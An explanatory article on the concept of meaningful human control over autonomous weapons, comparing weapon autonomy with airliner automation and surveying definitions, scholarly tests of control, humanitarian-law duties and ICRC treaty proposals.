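# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and automated aircraft

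## Weapons, aircraft and the people who supervise them

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power over a machine to decide its effects and answer for them. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase to arms control in 2013, applying it to weapons that can find and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Civil aviation has dealt with a related problem for longer. Airliners have flown themselves for much of each journey for decades while two pilots watch, and accident investigators have built up a large public record of how crews and automatic systems fail together, which does not exist for autonomous weapons.

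### Automation and autonomy

An automated system responds according to fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autopilot set to hold 10,000 metres, for example, measures the altitude, compares it with the setting and moves the controls to correct any difference. An autonomous system is given a goal and determines how to reach it. A drone sent to search a valley may plan its own route and change it when cloud moves in.

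*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) survey of 381 military systems with autonomous functions, found no settled boundary between automated and autonomous systems. Some specialists regard autonomous machines as automated ones with more complex internal workings. Others, including Andrew Williams, who co-edited a NATO volume on the subject, distinguish the two by predictability, which is hard to measure on a real machine. In their view, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

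A weapon's sophistication is a poor guide to how much it worries people. A land mine is simple, yet no person picks its victim, while a far more sophisticated missile may attack only the ship that an officer chose. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, so its use does not separate the weapons that worry people from the rest either. SIPRI's researchers preferred to ask which of a machine's functions run without a person. Many people object to a weapon that picks its own targets, but few object to one that only navigates for itself.

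The dispute matters because the definition determines what a ban would cover. The U.S. Department of Defense's current policy is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the White House has since told the department to update. The policy counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Guns that navies have used for decades fit that definition. The British defence ministry's 2017 definition, which SIPRI reproduced, required a system to be able to understand "higher-level" intent and direction, which no radar-guided gun can do. A government using the British definition could support a ban on autonomous weapons while giving up few or none of the weapons it owns.

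### In, on and out of the loop

A more common vocabulary starts from the person's place in the machine's cycle of sensing and acting.

A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track targets, but its operator must make the final decision to engage, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Similarly, a change to a Boeing airliner's programmed route does not take effect until a pilot presses the execute key.

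A person on the loop watches the machine and can stop it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at incoming rockets by itself while an operator stands ready to halt it. Pilots supervising an automatic landing have much the same role.

A person out of the loop neither approves the system's actions nor supervises them. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, searches for an enemy radar transmitter and destroys it without human approval. The nearest equivalent in civil aviation is an emergency system for small aircraft. If the pilot collapses and nobody else aboard can fly, the system chooses an airport and lands the plane.

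These labels describe how people use a machine as much as the machine itself. Anduril marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", although its chief executive described a stricter practice. Just Security's analysis concludes more generally that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. An order or a software setting can change that choice.

The labels also match the rules less neatly than officials sometimes suggest. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though Pentagon officials and others often say it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it expressly counts weapons that an operator can override as autonomous. A Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For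 AI In Setting Military Targets*, described an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. The revision contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers often call the steps of an attack the kill chain. To destroy a column of tanks, for example, an army must find the column, identify it, decide to attack, engage, and assess the result.

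Cameras, radar, radio receivers and other sensors are used to find targets. Software can search their output for hours without tiring. To identify what the sensors have found, it compares the data with stored patterns, such as a tank's outline or heat signature. SIPRI's researchers stress that computers do this by mathematical methods quite unlike human sight, so a machine may fail to recognise an image that a person could easily identify.

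The decision is whether to attack a particular object, at that moment and in those surroundings. A decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject, can rank the candidates and recommend one. If the machine makes the selection itself, the weapon is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if its software acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to an operator, prioritises selected targets, times the shot and homes in, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets it engages.

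Engagement has long been the easiest step to automate. A "fire and forget" missile needs no steering after launch. Assessment is harder to automate. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike and detect a burning tank, but finding out who else died may take people on the ground and a lot of time.

With an autonomous weapon, the human decision is still part of this sequence, but it comes earlier and covers more. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*. After activation, the system strikes when its sensor data fit a generalised "target profile", such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radio signal. The person who switched it on has accepted attacks on whatever fits the profile. In a position paper, the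 ICRC (2026) adds that this user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

Selecting a group of targets falls between choosing one tank and accepting anything that looks like a tank, and it is contested. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but does not count a model of tank as one. Just Security's analysis tests this rule with a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the formation the commander chose no longer exists. It is unclear whether the drones may now find and attack the tanks one by one, or who would be responsible if they attacked unlawfully.

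### The phases of an airline flight

Airline pilots also hand over their work to automation in parts. They normally take off by hand and engage the autopilot soon afterwards. The autopilot then follows a route the pilots have loaded into the flight computer and checked, and climbs or descends to altitudes they set as air traffic controllers approve them. In cruise the crew mostly monitors the fuel, the weather, the engines and whether the aircraft is flying as they set it to.

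Flight-envelope protection works differently, because it can limit the pilots themselves. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. In many modern airliners, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. If an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers in their normal mode raise the nose only as far as they can without causing a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. On Boeing's 777 and 787, the controls resist the same pull with increasing force, but the pilot has the final say and can overcome the resistance by pulling harder.

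For an automatic landing, the aircraft follows radio beams from the runway. Near the ground it uses a radio altimeter to determine when to raise the nose, then touches down and keeps to the centreline. The runway equipment, the aircraft and the crew all need approval for automatic landings. Pilots use them mainly in poor visibility and still land by hand most of the time. Throughout the approach they check that the aircraft is doing what it should, and they can break off the landing and climb away.

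In a paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2019) cited aircraft autopilots as evidence that industry standards for safety-critical machines set strict requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation. The comparison is useful but limited. Controllers, beacons and other aircraft help an airliner arrive safely, while a weapon faces people trying to make it fail, and the Pentagon's list of causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys. Nobody can recall a shell after firing it, whereas an airliner's crew can usually abandon a landing and try again.

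### Four systems and what their operators do

| System | Before it acts | While it acts | When a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Crew plans the mission | Crew flies it over a data link, picks the target and fires | Up to weapon release, sometimes later |
| Ship's close-in defence gun | Crew sets the engagement criteria and switches on automatic mode | Operator watches the gun detect, select and fire | At any moment, if seconds are enough |
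| Loitering munition | Operator launches it towards a target or an area | From piloting it to nothing at all, depending on the model | Until the final dive, or not after launch |
| Airliner | Pilots load and check the route | Pilots monitor, change settings and take over when needed | Throughout the flight |

The drone is the least autonomous of the three weapons, though to many people it looks the most futuristic. Its crew may be on another continent, but A News notes that a human can still make every decision about targets and force when a drone is operated remotely.

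An automatic defensive gun leaves its operator little time to intervene. SIPRI's survey describes systems such as the American Phalanx, in which a radar detects and tracks incoming missiles or aircraft, and a computer ranks them, selects one and can open fire. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds, so an operator who had to approve each shot might well do so too late. The Pentagon exempts such weapons from its special senior review if an operator supervises them, they fire at materiel and not at people, and they defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attack. The gun is therefore acceptable largely because its task is narrow, and the operator's power to stop it is only a weak additional safeguard.

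A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles, waits and then dives onto its target. The operator's role varies widely between models. A person piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, although the weapon's guidance could pursue a selected target even after losing the data link. The Harpy's operator did not pilot it. A rule for "loitering munitions" would therefore cover weapons that raise quite different problems.

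### Three duties in attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons and imposes three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A soldier carrying a rifle is a lawful target, but a shepherd carrying one to ward off wolves is not, nor is a soldier who has dropped his weapon and raised his hands. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander may accept some risk to a night watchman to destroy a large ammunition depot, but may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper. Precaution means doing what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing the hour and the weapon, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off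 the strike if the facts change. A crew about to bomb a bridge may have to wait until a bus has crossed.

A target profile can help a weapon identify military objects, since the signal of an air-defence radar, for example, is good evidence of one. But no signal shows how much that radar matters to today's battle, or how many people are asleep in the house beside it. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such assessments, A News reports. A commander can make some of them in advance by limiting where and for how long the weapon is switched on, though a bus may still enter the area after that decision.

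### The bodies that make the rules

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *ΟΗΕ* (2026). They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blame years of stalemate largely on states that exploited this rule.

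A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the parties created in 2016 after three rounds of informal meetings, does the drafting. The group also admits non-member states and non-governmental organisations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2026 the parties gave the group two years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether the instrument will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

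Aviation has stronger institutions than weapons do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets worldwide standards, which its council can adopt by a two-thirds vote. National and regional authorities turn these into binding rules. The two most influential are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both certify aircraft designs before airlines may fly them and can ground a type that proves unsafe. No international body has such powers over weapons, and each state checks its own.

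For a gun, a drone or an airliner, someone has to settle who must be able to know what the machine is about to do, who decides, who can stop it and until when, and who is accountable if it kills the wrong people.

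## What makes human control meaningful

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine, published two years earlier, was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, then called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor readings. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the controlling system could be shown to assess legal principles properly.

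Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) pointed out the gap between the two statements. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little. The organisation asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object as a target, the aim of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

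Requiring a person to act before a weapon fires is not enough by itself to make human control meaningful. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without them, but they never have grounds to refuse. An electrical relay between the light and the gun would fire it at the same times.

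Speakers soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that people could take the shorter phrase to mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. These are different demands. An army may test a weapon thoroughly, guard it well and be able to switch it off at will, and still not know what it will hit in a particular attack.

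### Three tests for weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then both at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, started from the weapons that armies already use. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they argued that a definition of meaningful human control that condemned most accepted weapons would be little help in identifying what autonomy changes. They had in mind the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's 2014 demand that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. They replied that soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone can't be recalled after it leaves a sling.

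Their own test has three parts:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range passes this test of meaningful control, even though all the pilot's information comes from sensors and computers and the missile steers itself. The crew of an automatic defensive gun also passes, because the crew members decide when the gun is on and supervise it. The person at the light fails because they don't have enough information.

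Starting from existing practice keeps the test realistic, but if whatever armies do without controversy counts as adequate control, the standard will loosen as practice does. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list how much weight to give current practice among the questions still to be negotiated. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes ran Article 36.

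They treat control as something people build up before, during and after an attack. Before the attack, designers and buyers must make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent to an ordinary user, and specify the settings in which it may operate. During the attack, a commander needs accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, must act while that information is current, and must be able to intervene in time. Afterwards, someone must be accountable, and knowing this should make everyone in the chain more careful.

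The strictest part of Roff and Moyes's test is that people must exercise judgement attack by attack, at the lowest, tactical level. They infer this from the law of armed conflict, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A general who approves a campaign cannot supply that judgement, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a new order. Otherwise "attack" could be read so broadly that a single authorisation covered a whole region for a week, including strikes that would have been unlawful if judged separately. Roff and Moyes admit that no one has defined the limits of an attack in practical terms. One attack may involve several shots at several objects, so their test does not settle when a new judgement is required.

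*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts the measures available to a military into three groups. A military can limit the weapon itself by narrowing its target profile, range, running time or explosive effect. It can control the environment, for example by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up fences and warning signs on land. It can also arrange for people to supervise the weapon and intervene. The combination of measures must give users reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and leave them exercising real judgement over the use of force.

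One kind of measure can partly make up for another. If an enemy might jam the radio link, supervision is unreliable, so the weapon needs tighter limits on its targets and running time. The researchers think a weapon used against objects such as tanks might need no supervisor in some narrow circumstances. They think a weapon used against people will probably always need supervision or direct control, because a soldier can surrender at any moment and limits on area or running time would not stop the weapon from attacking him.

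Supervision takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate a robot safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload it carries, and one safety officer. A drone with one payload would therefore need three people. The researchers also warn that a person who rubber-stamps a computer's proposals does not turn an autonomous weapon into a remotely controlled one.

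The table applies the three tests to five cases. Horowitz and Scharre discuss the first three cases, and the verdicts on the other two follow from the wording of each test.

| Case | Horowitz and Scharre | Roff and Moyes | Boulanin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person fires whenever a light comes on | Fails: no informed decision | Fails: no understanding of the attack | In effect an autonomous weapon, despite the button |
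| Supervised gun firing at incoming missiles | Passes | Passes if the salvo counts as one attack | Passes with narrow targets and civilians kept clear |
| Missile fired at a chosen aircraft beyond sight | Passes | Passes: one attack, one judgement | Not autonomous, since the pilot chose the target |
| Weapon hunting vehicles over a wide area for a day | Depends on what the operator knows | Fails if it begins a new attack without an order | Fails without much tighter limits |
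| Unsupervised weapon that targets people | Depends on what the operator knows | Depends on whether each attack had its own judgement | Very probably fails |

The disagreement is greatest over a weapon that searches for targets for a day. Horowitz and Scharre might be satisfied if the operator had excellent intelligence about an empty desert, while Roff and Moyes would still want a new order before each attack.

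### Tracking and tracing

These tests list what people need to have control, but they do not explain why those things amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look for the explanation in the philosophy of free will. They wanted an account that would also cover machines such as self-driving cars.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In this theory, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic may see that someone in the street needs help and agree that he ought to go, but stay indoors out of fear. His mind causes what he does, yet he lacks the control that responsibility requires. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has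 knowingly adopted the coin as her method and cannot blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and apply adapted versions of the two conditions to people and machine together.

The first they call tracking, a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts, so that the person would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if two statements are true:

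- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

A correct answer on one occasion proves little, since a broken detector that always reports "no children" is right whenever there are none.

A system under meaningful human control must track both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. If the reason for a strike disappears, the system must change what it does. To show how a system can fail to do this, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon could similarly do very well on a test range by relying on a feature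 unrelated to whether a target is lawful.

A system can satisfy the tracking condition without a person approving each shot, as long as it responds to the relevant human reasons. Those reasons may belong to a designer, a legislator or a commander, with any number of devices between that person and the effect. A highly autonomous machine can therefore meet the condition, and putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that a machine will meet it. A machine built for a wicked purpose can also meet it by responding to its owners' bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system.

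Their other condition, tracing, connects the outcome with a person. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing he would drive. For an autonomous system, what the system does must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold him or her to account for its effects, so a signature on a form is not enough.

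Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before relying on the system, the pilot should check, or have someone else check, that it will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but did not, and later cannot prevent a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. If he did all he could and the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

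Either condition can hold without the other. An officer who lays mines, knowing perfectly well that they cannot tell a soldier from a child, satisfies tracing, but the mines do not track. A weapon that responded to every relevant reason through workings that no designer or user understood would satisfy tracking and fail tracing. (Whether anyone can fairly be blamed in such a case is the problem of the responsibility gap.)

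Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account explains more than the tests for weapons do, but it is harder to apply. They accept that engineers will need a threshold for how reliably a system must respond to moral reasons, but do not set one. People who disagree about which moral reasons are relevant will also disagree about whether a system tracks them.

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried in 2023 to bring the theory closer to engineering by proposing four properties that a team can design for. First, the team should specify the morally significant situations in which the system ought to operate. This extends the operational design domain, the engineering term for the stated conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. Second, people and software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. Third, anyone who bears responsibility needs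 the ability and authority to match it. Fourth, the system's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. For a loitering munition, the first property might mean a written rule against searching towns, and under the third, a commander could not blame an operator who had no working radio link. A reviewer can check for such a rule or link more easily than for "responsiveness to reasons", though someone must still judge how much authority is enough.

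### Control spread over many people

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose their targets, objects to looking for control in one operator at one moment. Boulanin and colleagues draw on her work to note that control over an attack may be distributed among many people at different steps of a targeting process, including mission planning. Horowitz and Scharre describe a pilot sent to bomb a fixed target who may have had no part in identifying or selecting it, because lawyers, staff and commanders did that work before takeoff. The pilot knows little about the target, but few people would conclude that nobody controlled the strike.

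The objection counts against any test that requires one person to know everything. Horowitz and Scharre avoid this problem by letting operators rely on others' decisions, with each person answering for his or her own part. Boulanin and colleagues also want safeguards throughout the chain of command, but insist that earlier involvement cannot replace control measures at the point of use. Roff and Moyes are even stricter about orders from higher up.

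The critics of autonomous weapons have the stronger argument where the weapon finds its own target. In the planned bombing, knowledge of the target is divided among many people, but someone has studied that building. When a weapon searches for anything that fits a target profile, no one involved has examined the particular object it will strike, and adding more planners does not change that. The planners can still decide how much the weapon will encounter.

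### Limits on area and time

Sensor-fused artillery shells already search a patch of ground for a signature, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and strike the first object that matches. Article 36 pointed out in a November 2013 memorandum that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. The commander cannot choose which object the shell strikes, but does choose where it searches, and knows roughly how large the patch is and how briefly the shell will search it.

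A simple calculation shows why this matters. The numbers are invented for illustration:

Expected wrong engagements = density of look-alike objects × area searched × chance of misrecognition

Suppose there are 0.5 look-alikes per square kilometre and the weapon mistakes 1% of them for targets. On a mission covering 4 km², it encounters two look-alikes on average, so the expected number of wrong engagements is 0.5 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02, or one every 50 missions. On a mission covering 400 km², it encounters 200 on average and the expected number rises to two per mission, even though the sensor, the software and the operator's training are the same. Engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.01% to get back to 0.02 over the larger area by improving the sensor alone.

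A longer search has a similar effect, because more vehicles can enter the area. If ten more look-alikes drive into the small area every hour, a weapon that searches it for six hours meets 62 of them instead of two, and the expected number of wrong engagements rises from 0.02 to 0.62. The person who sets a boundary and a timer therefore exercises control before launch, even if no one can intervene afterwards. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes time, geography and discernment as the three factors in a test of meaningful human control.

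The formula leaves out a good deal:

- **Who is harmed.** A parked tractor and a full school bus each count as one.
- **Clustering.** An average density hides a market or a busy road, and 4 km² of town may be far more dangerous than 400 km² of open sea.
- **Repeated errors.** A weapon that mistakes one model of bus for an armoured vehicle may do so every time, and an enemy can deliberately create look-alikes.
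- **Ammunition.** A weapon with one warhead can make only one wrong engagement, so a result of 2 fits a swarm or a weapon that can fire repeatedly.
- **Unlawful attacks on real targets.** The weapon may recognise a tank correctly while its crew is surrendering, or while it stands beside a crowded clinic.

A commander knows less about a larger area. In a background paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016) argues that, when surroundings are equally complex, a larger area and a longer running time necessarily mean less control. The commander's intentions may also change after launch. Article 36 does not set a maximum area. It describes a group of fighting vehicles spread over more and more ground, and asks at what point the commander would understand too little to make a reasonable legal assessment. It concedes that neither existing law nor its own list of elements gives an immediate answer.

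### The charge of vagueness

Critics regard the lack of a clear definition as the idea's main fault. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without one the phrase risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", which would shift the debate to what "meaningful" means and might make governments think they had solved a problem they had only named. After the two proposed components of meaningful human control, CNAS (2015), in remarks for the Geneva meeting of April 2015, called the components important for understanding control over existing weapons, but took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it. Supporters accept part of the criticism. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even those who favour the requirement have not settled what it demands.

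In the 2016 paper, Article 36 replies that the critics are fixating on an adjective. It argues that states would still have to decide what people must know and be able to do if the word were "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary", and that "meaningful" is a placeholder for that decision. The organisation says it always offered the phrase as a way to structure the debate, not as its conclusion.

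The American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is at least as open as "meaningful human control", so those who prefer it cannot fairly object that the latter is vague. The law of armed conflict also relies on open terms. Article 36 noted in 2013 that nobody can explain where the tipping point in the rule of proportionality lies. Commanders still apply the rule, with the help of legal advisers, manuals and decades of argument over particular strikes.

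The reply is weaker as a defence of using the phrase alone in a legal rule, because meaningful human control has no comparable body of decided cases. A commander can't tell from the word "meaningful" whether 40 km² is too large an area. The phrase is clear enough to exclude the person at the light, and a weapon released to roam and kill without reporting to anyone. For the cases in between, people have to add limits on targets, area, time and supervision, which can be quite specific even if no one agrees on what "meaningful" means. The text adopted in Geneva in 2026 refers to control and human judgement instead.

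## The case for a treaty with bans and limits

Most people who want a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave many of them legal. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to ban two kinds and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, want much the same. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in 2026 that states start negotiating such rules, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The ICRC repeated its demand after that year's conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, according to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026).

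### Two bans and five limits

The first ban would cover weapons that users cannot understand, predict and explain well enough to limit their effects. In its December 2025 legal paper, the ICRC gives weapons that incorporate machine learning, and certain swarms, as likely examples.

The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty wording that would outlaw any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents a person. The wording resembles that of the ban on anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off.

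Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. The last column of the table uses invented figures to apply the limits to an imaginary loitering munition that finds and attacks air-defence radars.

| Limit | What the ICRC wants | Radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only objects that are military by nature | Strikes air-defence radars and nothing else |
| Duration and area | A cap on running time and on the area searched | Searches 4 km² for 30 minutes |
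| Scale | A cap on the number of engagements | Carries one warhead |
| Situation | No civilians or civilian objects present | Flies over desert with no road or settlement |
| Supervision | A person can watch, intervene and switch it off, as far as feasible; otherwise it disables or destroys itself | Operator can call off the dive; munition destroys itself if the radio link fails |

The draft before states in August 2026 already prohibited the use of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It did not ban targeting people, and it dropped an earlier restriction limiting targets to those that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both provisions but still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Bonnie Docherty took a similar position in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a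 statement to delegates in Geneva, saying that a ban on targeting people could wait for the negotiations. The Stop Killer Robots coalition also backed the draft as a starting point in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), but worried that so much discussion of legal compliance might overshadow the broader importance of human control.

### One activation, several attacks

The legal argument starts from the fact that the law of armed conflict places obligations on people. According to a 2024 submission by the ICRC to the UN Secretary-General, the law requires anyone who uses a weapon to anticipate, control and limit its effects. The user of an autonomous weapon has to do all of this before switching it on.

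Roff and Moyes only partly settled what counts as an attack. The ICRC's legal paper treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and strikes a person or object as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. A commander who releases a weapon able to strike six vehicles may therefore be launching six attacks at once. She must be satisfied that all six will be lawful without knowing which vehicles the weapon will strike, or where and when. She can do this only if the possible strikes are few, and similar enough for one judgement to cover them all. The limits in the table are meant to ensure this.

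This reading is more permissive than Roff and Moyes's demand for a new order before each attack, but it is still strict because the user is accountable for every reasonably foreseeable strike, including those that never happen.

The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable weapons because a user who cannot tell what will trigger a weapon is in effect firing blind. Existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, which raises the question of what a new ban would add. The ICRC concedes that a rigorous weapon review, a state's legal check of a new weapon, should already produce many of the limits it wants. But it argues that states disagree about what the existing rules require, and that an agreed text would settle some of these disagreements.

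The boundary of the ban is less clear than its supporters sometimes suggest. No weapon is perfectly predictable, since even artillery shells scatter, and the ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty", without giving a figure. Its examples are also broad. Software that keeps learning after launch may well behave in ways nobody tested. But a missile may instead carry an image classifier that finished training at the factory, so its behaviour at least stays fixed during testing. A treaty that treated both as unpredictable would ban some weapons because of the method their engineers used, regardless of the test results.

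### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

A soldier who surrenders or is left defenceless by a wound can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. There is no agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that France, Belgium and Cameroon are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire treat it as a request to talk. Sensors reduce soldiers to shapes and movements, so one laying down a rifle may look much like one about to aim it. Wounded soldiers are no easier to recognise. They may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help, and a machine could mistake that movement for an advance.

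Civilians present a similar problem, since they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same thing whatever his motive, but he is a lawful target during the theft if he is helping the other side and remains protected if he wants the weapons for personal gain.

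The ICRC also points to the prohibition on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If an army sent a swarm that couldn't recognise surrender against a whole unit, it could expect the swarm to kill many soldiers who had already given up. Depending on the circumstances, that might break the rule even if nobody had ordered the swarm to kill everyone.

Human soldiers also misread gestures, and some shoot prisoners out of fear or revenge, which machines don't feel. The ICRC admits that these judgements are already complex for people, and it accepts in *New Technologies of Warfare* that technology can make weapons more precise and military decisions better informed. But it argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts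 have brought civilians no better outcomes. This is weak evidence about whether a machine or an infantryman is better at recognising a surrender, because the destruction in a war also depends on what commanders choose to attack and how many civilian deaths they accept.

A better reply is that a soldier who misjudges a gesture of surrender could have judged it correctly, and the next soldier may do so, whereas a weapon whose target profile contains nothing about surrender will strike every time. This holds for weapons that identify targets by heat and outline, but it could fail for later ones. If machines came to recognise surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, the legal case for banning them would have to rest on the claim that a person must make the judgement whatever the error rate. The ICRC makes that claim when it says that people cannot delegate decisions about lawfulness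 to a machine process.

Autonomous weapons are harder to distinguish from artillery, because gunners shelling a trench from 20 kilometres away cannot see soldiers surrendering either. But the gunners have chosen that trench, and their shells land within a minute or two, whereas a loitering munition may strike hours after launch, when the situation could have changed. This difference shrinks as the weapon's search gets shorter and covers a smaller area. An autonomous weapon that searched one trench for 30 seconds might endanger surrendering soldiers no more than a shell would, yet the proposal would ban it. The proposal's supporters accept this because they want a rule that is simple to apply.

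### Buses, trucks and tanks

Objects can change status too. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A hill may qualify by its location, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross by its purpose, and a hotel by its use while troops are sleeping there.

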